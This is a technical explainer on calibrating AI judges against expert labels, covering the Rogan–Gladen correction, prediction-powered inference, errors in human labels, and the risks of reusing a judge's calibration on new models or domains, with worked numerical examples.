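The statement lists the models separately for the same reason that Starna's schedule divides absorbance into bands. Combining all 300 bad answers would give a catch rate of 78% ± 5, far above the 60% for model C. Model C is the strongest of the three, since the experts passed 84% of its answers, compared with 76% for B and 65% for A. The judge may therefore be worse at catching stronger models' mistakes, but three models are too few to establish a trend or extend it to a fourth.

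## Calibrating an AI judge against human labels

The example range statement for Model J contains two kinds of rate. Sensitivity (q₁) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity (q₀) is the share of bad answers that it fails. A team can use these two rates to convert the judge's pass rate for a model into an estimate of the pass rate experts would have given.

### The procedure

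1. The team draws a random sample of outputs from the population it wants to cover.
2. Experts label each output good or bad under the rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The team runs the judge on the same outputs, with the prompt, model version and settings it will use later.
4. The share of good outputs that the judge passed is the estimate of q₁, and the share of bad outputs that it failed is the estimate of q₀.
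5. The team runs the judge on a larger set of unlabelled outputs, the test set, and records the pass rate p.

The labelled outputs used for calibration should be separate from those the team used to improve the judge's prompt, because the prompt may fit the latter unusually well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that software for building AI judges rarely keeps the two sets apart.

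### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Here θ is the true share of good outputs in the test population. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good outputs and wrongly passes a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

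Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and passes 80% of a model's outputs. The estimated share of good outputs is then θ = (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50/0.60 = 0.833. In a test set of 1,000 outputs, about 833 are good and 167 are bad. The judge passes about 750 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

The equation for p is a calibration curve of the same form as the force sensor's, r = a + bx. The judge's pass rate is the reading, and the slope is q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J. The slope is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge no better than chance, and 0.6 here. A laboratory has to assume that a force sensor's response is linear. The judge's response is linear by arithmetic as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same, though no theory guarantees that they do.

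Because the slope is less than one, raw pass rates understate the differences between models. This judge would give a pass rate of 48% to a model with 30% good outputs, and 84% to a model with 90%. It overrates models with less than 75% good outputs and underrates those with more. Its pass rate can fall below 30% or rise above 90% only by chance, so a pass rate of 95% on a large test set would show that the calibration does not fit that model.

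### The uncertainty of a corrected result

The test sample and the calibration sample are both finite, so p, q₁ and q₀ are all uncertain. Lee and colleagues combine the three contributions. The standard uncertainty of θ is

u(θ) = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J,

where n is the number of test outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration sample.

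With 1,000 test outputs and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the example gives 83.3% with an expanded uncertainty of 9.7 percentage points. If the judge graded a million outputs instead, the uncertainty would fall only to 8.7 points, because the rest comes from the calibration. A team that ignored the calibration would report the raw pass rate as 80% ± 2.5 points, an interval that does not contain 83.3%.

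The correction divides every error in its numerator by J, so uncertainty grows quickly as the judge gets worse. The table keeps θ at 0.833 and uses the same sample sizes as before.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Expanded uncertainty of θ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 25 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 83 |

A force sensor that gives a very weak signal has the same problem, because a small error in the signal means a large error in the force.

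Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind q₁ and q₀, and adjust p similarly, before computing their published intervals. Without this, if a judge caught ten out of ten bad outputs, its specificity would appear to be known exactly. In simulations with the example's sensitivity and specificity, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of θ.

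They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The calibration and test votes for each model came from the same pool, so this does not test whether a calibration transfers to another model.

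A judge that agrees closely with humans still needs the correction. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is presumably because even a small bias looks significant when a judge's scores have little scatter.

### When a judge saves human labels

The 200 labels in the example could instead be used on 200 random outputs of the model under test. That would give an expanded uncertainty of 5.3 points without a judge, compared with 9.7 points with one.

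Lee and colleagues work out when the judge does better, assuming a random calibration sample and unlimited judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be at least 0.71. If both are 0.95, the judge does better for any model whose outputs are between about 6% and 94% good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

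Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with a known answer key. The judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings, even with the best possible split between good and bad calibration outputs. It never did on a similar benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right almost as often.

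The case for using a judge is much stronger if one calibration works for several models. With 200 labels for ten models like the one in the example, direct checking allows 20 labels per model and gives an uncertainty of about 17 points. A shared calibration would reduce the uncertainty to 9.7 points for each model, although any error in q₁ and q₀ would affect all ten estimates.

### Prediction-powered inference

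Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from human labels on the judged model's own outputs and uses the judge only to improve the estimate. The commonly used version is *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023).

Suppose experts pass 81% of 200 random outputs from a model. The judge passes 77% of the same 200, but 80% of another 1,000 outputs from that model. The labelled outputs were probably a little worse than average, so the estimate should be higher than 81%. PPI++ calculates

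θ = (experts' pass rate) + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the labelled set).

The weight λ depends on how useful the judge is. For the judge in the example, the best value is about 0.43, which gives an estimate of 0.81 + 0.43 × 0.03 = 0.823. The original method, PPI, always used a weight of one. A weight of zero gives the experts' pass rate alone.

The next table compares the methods for the same judge when humans label 200 randomly chosen outputs and the judge alone grades another 1,000. The true share of good outputs is again 83.3%.

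| Method | Expanded uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.3 |
| PPI | 5.7 |
| PPI++ | 4.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.9 |

PPI does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge, a weakness that Angelopoulos and colleagues designed PPI++ to fix. The large gap between PPI and Rogan–Gladen is also typical. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

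The gain from PPI++ is still modest. Even unlimited judge verdicts would only reduce the uncertainty to 4.4 points, because the judge's verdicts explain 31% of the variance in the experts' labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if it explains more than 40% of the variance and too poor to use if it explains less than 20%. Arawjo's software does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels.

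When labels are scarce, a team can also restrict q₁ and q₀ to plausible intervals and estimate them together with θ. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, using intervals calculated from the labelled outputs. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, but the estimate is somewhat biased if the intervals are wrong.

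### What each method assumes about a new model

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new model's outputs as on the calibration outputs. The new model may be much better or worse than the old ones, as long as the judge recognises its good outputs and its bad outputs as often as it did for the old models. PPI++ does not need this assumption, but its labelled outputs have to be a random sample of the outputs under test, so a new model needs new labels.

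Reusing an old PPI correction can fail even if the judge's error rates do not change. Suppose the team labelled outputs from a model and found that 50% were good. The judge in the example passes 60% of them, so the PPI correction is to subtract 10 points. For a new model with 83.3% good outputs, the judge passes 80%. Subtracting 10 points gives 70%, whereas Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 83.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

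| | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labelled outputs | Any models on which the judge has the same error rates | The judged model itself |
| Needed for a new model | Judge verdicts | Judge verdicts and new human labels |
| Needed for a new judge | Its verdicts on the old labelled outputs | Its verdicts on the old labelled outputs |
| Effect of a very poor judge | Uncertainty grows without limit | Result falls back on the human labels |

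*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a team can share one PPI++ calibration between models without bias only by setting λ to 1/J, which turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen. Saving labels this way therefore makes the estimates sensitive to changes in the judge's error rates. Fiedler also found real cases where a shared calibration ranked two models in the wrong order.

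### The human label as a standard

All these calculations treat the experts' labels as correct. A calibration laboratory would include the uncertainty of its reference thermometer in the result. The most common evidence about the uncertainty of human labels is how often two people agree on a label.

Recent agreement figures vary widely. *MKA* (2026) and *sudo L7* (2026) report agreement on rubric criteria for professional tasks and software engineering. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators checked model responses for rubric violations, and in *ReviewMap* (2026) they classified peer-review comments. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compares a non-expert's labels with a professional team's on 90 items labelled from abstracts. Where available, the table gives Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

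| Source | Agreement between humans | Agreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *sudo L7* | 85% | 85–86% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 |
| *ReviewMap* | 88.1%, κ = 0.55 | κ = 0.63–0.69 |
| *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* | κ = 0.17 | κ = 0.17–0.26 (professional team) |

The percentages alone can mislead because they include agreement by chance. Humans agreed about equally often in *EUDAIMONIA* and *ReviewMap*, but the kappas imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement in *EUDAIMONIA* and 73% in *ReviewMap*. The *sudo L7* figures may be too high because the engineers saw the AI judges' verdict whenever the judges were unanimous.

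Agreement can also hide a constant error. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the judge agreed with human graders almost as well as they agreed with one another, but it was 6.4 points more lenient on average.

To account for label errors in the result, a team needs the experts' error rates. If two engineers agree 85% of the time, and each makes independent mistakes at the same rate, each is wrong about 8% of the time. Shared mistakes would make the true rate higher. A better method is to have a panel settle the correct labels for some outputs and check the experts against those labels. Choi and colleagues then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the experts themselves.

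Suppose experts correctly label 95% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. They would pass 80% of the outputs from a model whose true rate of good outputs is 83.3%. With 2,000 labels, the team would report 80% ± 1.8 points, a range that excludes the true value. If the experts' error rates are estimated from 100 good and 100 bad outputs settled by the panel, the corrected result is 83.3% ± 4.6 points. A metrologist would likewise correct for the known error of the standard and include the uncertainty of that correction in the result.

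The same label errors distort the judge's calibration. Of 1,000 outputs from this model, the experts label 200 as bad, but 42 of those are actually good. The judge passes most of the 42, so its specificity appears to be 57.5% instead of 70%. If the team used the distorted rates on a model with 50% good outputs, it would estimate that only 37% were good.

This calculation assumes that the experts and the judge make independent mistakes. If both miss the same fluent errors, the judge will look better than it is, and comparing it with those experts cannot reveal the problem. Using several judges does not remove errors in the labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) shows that when a few labels serve as the reference, their error affects the comparison with every judge equally.

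Discarding outputs on which experts disagree may remove the ones on which the judge is least accurate. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about 25% of the items, and the judge did best on items with high human agreement. Calibrating only on high-agreement items would overstate q₁ and q₀.

Some disagreement is a matter of taste, so there is no correct label. In those cases, the team can define a good output as one that most members of a trained panel would pass. The panel's vote becomes part of the measurand, and the uncertainty has to include the chance that another panel would vote differently. When agreement is as low as a kappa of 0.17, even this definition may not produce a usable standard.

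### What carries over without change

Both steps of the VIM's definition of calibration apply to the judge. The team establishes how pass rates relate to reference labels, then inverts the relation to get a result. The rules for combining uncertainties also apply. The total must include the standard's own uncertainty, and more readings cannot reduce the part that comes from calibration. All of this holds for new outputs from the calibrated population under the same conditions. Using the calibration for another model also requires assuming that q₁ and q₀ depend only on the judge and not on the model it is grading.

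## What happens when a judge's calibration is reused on other models

Suppose the team in the Rogan–Gladen example measured its judge's sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.70) on older models. The judge passes 80% of a new model's answers, so the corrected estimate is again 83%. But the new model's mistakes are more persuasive, and the judge catches only 50% of them instead of 70%, so the true share of good answers is 75%. Of 1,000 answers, 750 are good and 250 are bad, and the judge passes 675 of the good ones and 125 of the bad ones, or 800 in total.

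The team cannot detect this error from the pass rate. More labels from the older models would only make the team more confident in the wrong result. Increasing the labelled answers from 100 to 1,000 of each kind reduces the uncertainty from 9.7 points to 5.0, and the interval no longer includes the true 75%.

The error can also reverse a ranking. If 80% of an older model's answers are good and the calibration still holds for that model, the team correctly estimates 80%. The team then concludes that the new model is three points better, when it is actually five points worse.

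Fiedler derives a general formula for the error from a borrowed calibration:

error in θ = [θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀] / J.

Here θ is the new model's true share of good answers, Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the changes in sensitivity and specificity from the old models to the new one, and J is Youden's J on the old models. In the example, the error is 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.6, or 8.3 points. When most of a model's answers are good, a change in sensitivity causes a larger error than an equal change in specificity. If sensitivity had fallen by only 0.10 and specificity had stayed the same, the estimate would have been 12.5 points too low.

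### How the error rates change with stronger models

Persuasive mistakes are a realistic concern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model grade answers from all 15 without seeing the known correct answers. As the judged models became stronger, specificity fell substantially and sensitivity rose only slightly.

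Zhou and colleagues found no clear relation between a question's difficulty and specificity, so harder questions do not seem to explain why specificity falls for stronger models, even though these models mostly fail on harder questions. Difficulty mainly affected sensitivity, because judges recognised correct answers less often on hard questions. A team that moves to a stronger model and harder tasks together may therefore see both sensitivity and specificity fall. The two errors partly cancel in Fiedler's formula, though a team cannot rely on this.

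The 15 models were GPT-4o and open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all far behind today's best. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern for stronger models on very difficult mathematics, where judges checked each step of a solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. Sensitivity, the share of correct steps a judge accepts, also varied with the model being judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 93% on its own solutions but only 85% on GPT-5's.

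*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler kind of judge, which answers multiple-choice questions itself and marks another model's answer as correct if the two match. Such a judge fails correct answers to questions it got wrong, and passes wrong answers that match its own mistakes. The second error happens often. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

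An invented example shows how this changes the error rates. The judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. The weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and on no others, while the stronger model is right on all 80 and on ten of the other 20. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
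| Correct answers that the judge passes | 60 of 60 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 12 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Judge's pass rate | 72% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 89% |
| Specificity | 70% | 40% |

The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, the same pattern Kim and colleagues found in real data. If the team calibrates on the weaker model and applies the correction to the stronger one, it gets (0.86 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.70 = 80%, which is ten points too low. The uncorrected pass rate of 86% was only four points too low, so reusing a calibration on another model can increase the error.

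Most AI judges read the whole answer instead of matching it against their own, so a good argument can persuade them that an unfamiliar answer is right. That would raise sensitivity, but it would also let more persuasive mistakes pass. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of judge and judged model separately, which would require new labels for each model.

### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

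Fiedler directly tested reusing a judge's calibration on another model, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Fiedler chose Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models to be judged because they were about equally accurate. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. Qwen represented an existing model with labelled answers, and Gemma 3 represented a new model without labels. Fiedler therefore applied the judge's error rates measured on Qwen to both models and compared the results with the answer key.

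The table gives the results for Mistral Large. The differences are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject | J on Qwen | J on Gemma 3 | True difference | Difference in raw pass rates | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.516 | 0.397 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Biology | 0.382 | 0.094 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Law | 0.184 | 0.142 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
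| Engineering | 0.446 | 0.342 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than the other model, but the corrected result put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a team would have confidently reported the wrong order. In mathematics, the two models were practically equal and the judge's J differed much less between them, but the interval of −16 to −3 points still wrongly showed Gemma 3 to be worse.

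In biology, the judge had a different problem from the one in the opening example. Mistral Large missed about the same share of bad answers from Gemma 3 as from Qwen (specificity was 0.35 and 0.40), but it passed only 75% of Gemma 3's good answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. According to Fiedler's formula, this drop in sensitivity alone lowers the estimate for Gemma 3 by about 49 points. The actual estimate was 24%, although Gemma 3 was right 77% of the time.

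The engineering results do resemble the opening example. Mistral Large caught 80% of Qwen's bad answers but only 64% of Gemma 3's, so the calibration borrowed from Qwen put Gemma 3's corrected accuracy at 61% instead of 39%. With the same judge and the same two models, the borrowed calibration was far too generous in engineering and far too harsh in another subject, so a team could not have fixed it with a single adjustment for the newer model.

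Gemma 4 31B had the same difficulty as a judge in biology, with a J of 0.528 on Qwen and 0.181 on Gemma 3. Both judges passed 75% of Gemma 3's good biology answers, which suggests that the cause lay in those answers rather than in one judge. Gemma 3 may often have chosen the right letter after incomplete reasoning. The answer key would count such an answer as good, but the judges were told to pass only accurate and sufficient reasoning. Part of the apparent error would then arise because the judges assessed the reasoning while the reference labels recorded only whether the letter was right. Fiedler does not report how often this happened.

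For both judges, the correction moved the estimated difference further from the truth in all four subjects. The choice of models partly explains this. When two models share a calibration, the corrected difference is the difference in pass rates divided by J. If the models are equally good, any difference in their pass rates comes from chance or from the judge making errors at different rates on the two models, and dividing by J enlarges it.

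The correction works better when the models differ widely in accuracy. Suppose Qwen were right on 50% of the mathematics questions and Gemma 3 on 80%, and the judge's error rates were the same as in Fiedler's test. The judge's pass rates would differ by only 12 points. The borrowed calibration would widen this gap to 23 points, still short of the true 30. A shared calibration may be good enough to detect a large improvement from one generation to the next, but not to rank close competitors.

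Separate labels for Gemma 3 did not fully solve the problem in biology. The judge hardly distinguished Gemma 3's good answers from its bad ones (J = 0.094), and the interval for Gemma 3's accuracy ran from 0 to 100%. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the difference between them, which it estimated at about 14 points.

### Moving a judge's probabilities to another domain

Some judges estimate the probability that an answer is correct instead of giving a verdict. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction meant to calibrate these probabilities still works in a different domain.

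The two main corrections work on log-odds. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T, which a researcher fits to labelled answers. If the judge is overconfident, T is greater than one and probabilities move towards 0.5. With T = 2, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91, while 0.5 stays the same. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a and then adds a number b. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.52.

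The added number makes Platt scaling more flexible but also harder to transfer, because it depends on how common correct answers are in the domain used for fitting. Suppose only 2 of 24 answers there are correct, and the judge's scores don't separate them from the wrong ones. Platt scaling then gives every answer a probability of about 8%, which is far too low for a domain where 20 of 24 answers are correct. Temperature scaling can't produce this error, because it never moves a probability across 0.5.

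Afrin and Shihab used eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summaries and code, with 40 questions in each. They fitted each correction on 24 answers from one domain and tested it on 24 answers from another. Eight domains make 56 ordered pairs, so testing the eight main judges on every pair gave 448 transfers. Five more judges and a second judged model brought the total to 1,176.

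They measured success with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. The next table gives the share of the 448 main transfers in which a correction scored worse than the judge's original probabilities.

| Method | Fitted on another domain | Fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain |
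|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Both the method and the labels therefore contributed to the difference between 34% and 9%. Temperature scaling fitted on another domain was fairly safe, and 16 new labels improved it only a little. Platt scaling depended much more on having labels from the right domain.

Even the best of these results is only slightly better than giving every answer a probability of 0.5, which would produce a Brier score of 0.25. Temperature scaling with 16 new labels reduced the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243. Most of this improvement could come from making very overconfident judges less confident, without making them any better at recognising correct answers.

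Borrowed corrections were riskier for stronger judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another domain made the score worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model among the judges, it raised the average score from 0.232 to 0.284 (lower is better). Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered that score to 0.180 and never made it worse. The Claude result covers only 56 transfers, but it suggests that a borrowed correction can worsen probabilities that were already reasonably good.

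Afrin and Shihab also tried importance weighting, which gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new domain. It made no difference on the real data because there were hardly any such examples. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly which domain a question came from, so nearly every transfer was what metrology would call an extrapolation.

The judged models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters in the main experiment and about one billion in the second. A few of the eight domains had rough automatic labels, and the judges saw a reference answer, which makes grading easier. Each transfer changed the domain but kept the judged model the same, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about reusing a calibration on a stronger model.

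### Why a similar accuracy does not make a transfer safe

Afrin and Shihab prove with a small example that an old calibration can be unsafe to reuse even when the judged model's accuracy is the same in the old and new settings, say 50% in both. A team therefore can't rely on the accuracy gap, the difference between those two accuracies, to recognise a risky transfer.

In their example, a judge gives half of the answers a 0.75 probability of being correct and the other half 0.25. The table shows this for 200 answers in each of three domains. Calibration error is the average difference between the stated probability and the share of correct answers.

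| | Correct among 100 answers given 0.75 | Correct among 100 answers given 0.25 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 75 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| New domain A | 75 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| New domain B | 25 | 75 | 50% | 0.5 |

In both new domains, the accuracy gap is zero and the judge's probabilities have the same distribution. But the calibration works perfectly in domain A, while in domain B the judge gives most of its high probabilities to wrong answers. Accuracy is an average over all answers, so it does not determine which answers get the high probabilities.

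The argument also works for changes smaller than the complete reversal in domain B, which is unlikely in practice. For example, if 50 answers in each group were correct, accuracy would again be 50% and the calibration error would be 0.25.

In the real transfers, the accuracy gap was at best a weak predictor of the change in Brier score after Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and for the second judged model it was only 0.09. Fiedler's biology result, which involves two models instead of two domains, is similar because the models' accuracies differed by less than five points.

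### Judging models above the strongest reference

Neither Fiedler nor Afrin and Shihab tested what happens as the judged model becomes steadily more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) did, though the aim was to predict how well each model would do on harder tasks, rather than to grade answers as right or wrong. The judges worked from transcripts, the full records of how models had solved a task, and only from tasks that the models had solved correctly.

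This is useful when a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly everything and their scores no longer separate them. The researchers sorted models into half-year periods. Models from one period served as references with known capability, and the judge had to place the next period's models on the same scale. The researchers measured true capability by applying item response theory to results on the harder tasks.

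In the most successful method, pairwise judging, the judge reads two correct transcripts for the same task and picks the one from the more capable model. The researchers first calibrate this on pairs of reference models, by fitting

log-odds that the judge picks model A over model B = k × (θ_A − θ_B),

where θ is now a model's capability and k describes how sensitive the judge is to differences in it. They then solve the equation for the capability of a new model. If k is 1.5 and the judge picks the new model over a reference in 82% of comparisons, the log-odds are 1.52, and the new model is about one unit more capable than the reference. Like the force sensor, the judge has a calibration curve that the researchers extend beyond their highest reference.

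The extension worked well for the 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026. Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for giving every new model the average capability of the references. Its error did not grow as the new models moved further above the strongest reference, in any of the four domains tested (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity). The error did grow for three other methods, which rated single transcripts or predicted capability from features of the text.

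However, the extrapolation distances were short. By the study's overall capability estimates, no model in these two periods was more than about 0.9 units above the strongest reference. This is more like extrapolating from 1,500 to 2,000 kN than to a much larger force.

The method failed in mathematics in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The references and judges were older models that had not been trained to do this. The mean squared error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, which the judges placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. In the simplest version of item response theory, an error of 2.1 units means predicting that a model will solve 11% of a set of tasks when it solves 50%.

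The reasoning models all did better in mathematics than every reference model, but the judges' predictions put them all clearly below the strongest reference. Across all eight new models, pairwise judging had a larger error than predicting the references' average for each one. Hiding the written reasoning from the judge reduced the error for the reasoning models from 6.20 to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text may explain part of the failure. With only five models, though, a reduction of this size could also be due to chance.

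One of the simpler methods, which predicted capability from features such as transcript length, did much worse. Its mean squared error in mathematics for the same period was 578. Reasoning models presumably wrote far more than any reference model, so the method was extrapolating to lengths for which it had no data.

In one example from the study, two models correctly answered a physics question, one by recalling a standard result and the other by deriving it. The judge picked the second model, which was more capable, because of the derivation, but never mentioned that the derivation contained a mistake. This suggests that the judges respond to signs of ability, such as the presence of a derivation. A judge that relies on such signs can do well as long as better models produce more of them, but it can fail when a new type of model works in a different style.

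### Capability or kind

The three main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Fiedler | Afrin and Shihab | *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Pass or fail an answer | Give the probability that an answer is correct | Pick the more capable of two models |
| Change after calibration | Judged model | Domain | Judged models, half a year newer |
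| Difference in capability | Very small | None, same model | Up to about 0.9 units in the main tests |
| Source of true values | Answer key | Mostly automatic checks | Results on harder tasks |
| Number of judged models | 2 | 2 | 16 in the main tests |

These studies suggest that a change in the kind of model or task can matter more than a difference in capability. Fiedler found large errors when a calibration was reused between two models of nearly equal accuracy. Afrin and Shihab found harm even when the model stayed the same. Pairwise judging stayed accurate for models more capable than its reference models but failed when reasoning models were introduced.

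The last comparison is partly confounded because the first reasoning models were also unusually far ahead. By the study's overall estimates, they were between 0.8 and 1.5 units above the strongest reference in mathematics. But distance alone does not explain the failure. Two of the five models were only about 0.8 units above that reference, a distance at which pairwise judging worked in later periods, and the judges still placed them more than two units too low.

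A separate test in science supports the same conclusion. The researchers kept the references fixed and made predictions for both older and newer models. The mean squared error was 0.14 for models one period away and 0.59 for models two periods away, with no clear difference between older and newer models. If the judge's main problem had been that some models were too capable for it to assess, it should have done better on the older, weaker ones.

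The arrival of reasoning models broke the calibration in mathematics, where they brought a sharp rise in ability, but not in science. In early 2025, pairwise judging of the same new models in science had an error of 0.65, compared with 1.16 for the references' average.

Transfer between domains could also work in only one direction. Comparisons of coding transcripts predicted capability in mathematics and science about as well as comparisons of transcripts from those subjects did, but comparisons of mathematics transcripts predicted coding capability with 18 times the error of coding comparisons. Judges differ in this way too from a simple scale, where the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A.

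When judges grade answers, however, they miss more of the mistakes made by stronger models, as the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and *Hard2Verify* both found. This does not contradict the success of pairwise judging, because a judge can recognise that one correct solution is more skilful than another without being able to find the error in a wrong one. The evidence that distance does little harm comes only from pairwise comparisons.

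Newer models also increasingly produce other kinds of output, such as research reports based on dozens of searches. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on such research agents by planting a single fault in a copy of the agent's work and checking whether the judge scored the original higher. GPT-5.3-Codex scored the original higher for 26% of faults in the agent's reasoning, 55% of faults in its use of tools and 48% of faults in its final report. Ties counted as failures, so 50% is not the chance level. A team that calibrated its judge on short final answers would have little idea how many such faults the judge will miss.

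"Kind" is hard to use as an explanation because people tend to recognise a new kind only after a calibration has failed. A careful team could have treated reasoning models as outside the range from the start, because they were an obvious change. But Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were both small, general-purpose models with similar scores, and a team would have had no apparent reason to expect a judge to pass 99% of one model's good biology answers and 75% of the other's.

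To separate the two explanations, a team could use expert labels to calibrate a grading judge on one family of models, then test it on stronger models from the same family and on equally strong models from other families. If the judge's error rates changed mainly within the family, the team could try to extrapolate them along a capability scale. If they changed mainly between families, the team would need new labels for each new family, even one with similar benchmark scores.

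## Grading outputs that lie outside a judge's range

If a team's range statement covers only older models and the team has to grade a new one, it has four options. Each requires either new expert labels or an assumption in their place.

| Option | New expert labels | Main assumption | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the new model's answers | About 50 to several hundred | The labelled answers are typical of the new model | Share of good answers |
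| Make the grading easier | Enough to validate the method | The easier task gives the same verdict as the original one | Share of good answers |
| Compare the new model with an older version | None | The judge makes the same errors on both | Direction of a change |
| Extrapolate | None, if the team has labels for several generations | The judge's error rates change no more than they did before | A range of possible shares |

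We continue with the example of the judge from the previous section. Its sensitivity stayed at 0.90, but its specificity fell from 0.70 on older models to 0.50 on a new one. Using the old calibration, the team estimated that 83% of answers were good, but the true share was 75%. The options differ in how well they protect the team from this error.

### Extending the range with new labels

The safest option is to have experts label a random sample of the new model's answers, because the result then requires no assumption about the judge. With 200 labels alone, the expanded uncertainty is about 6 points. The new model then becomes another entry in the range statement.

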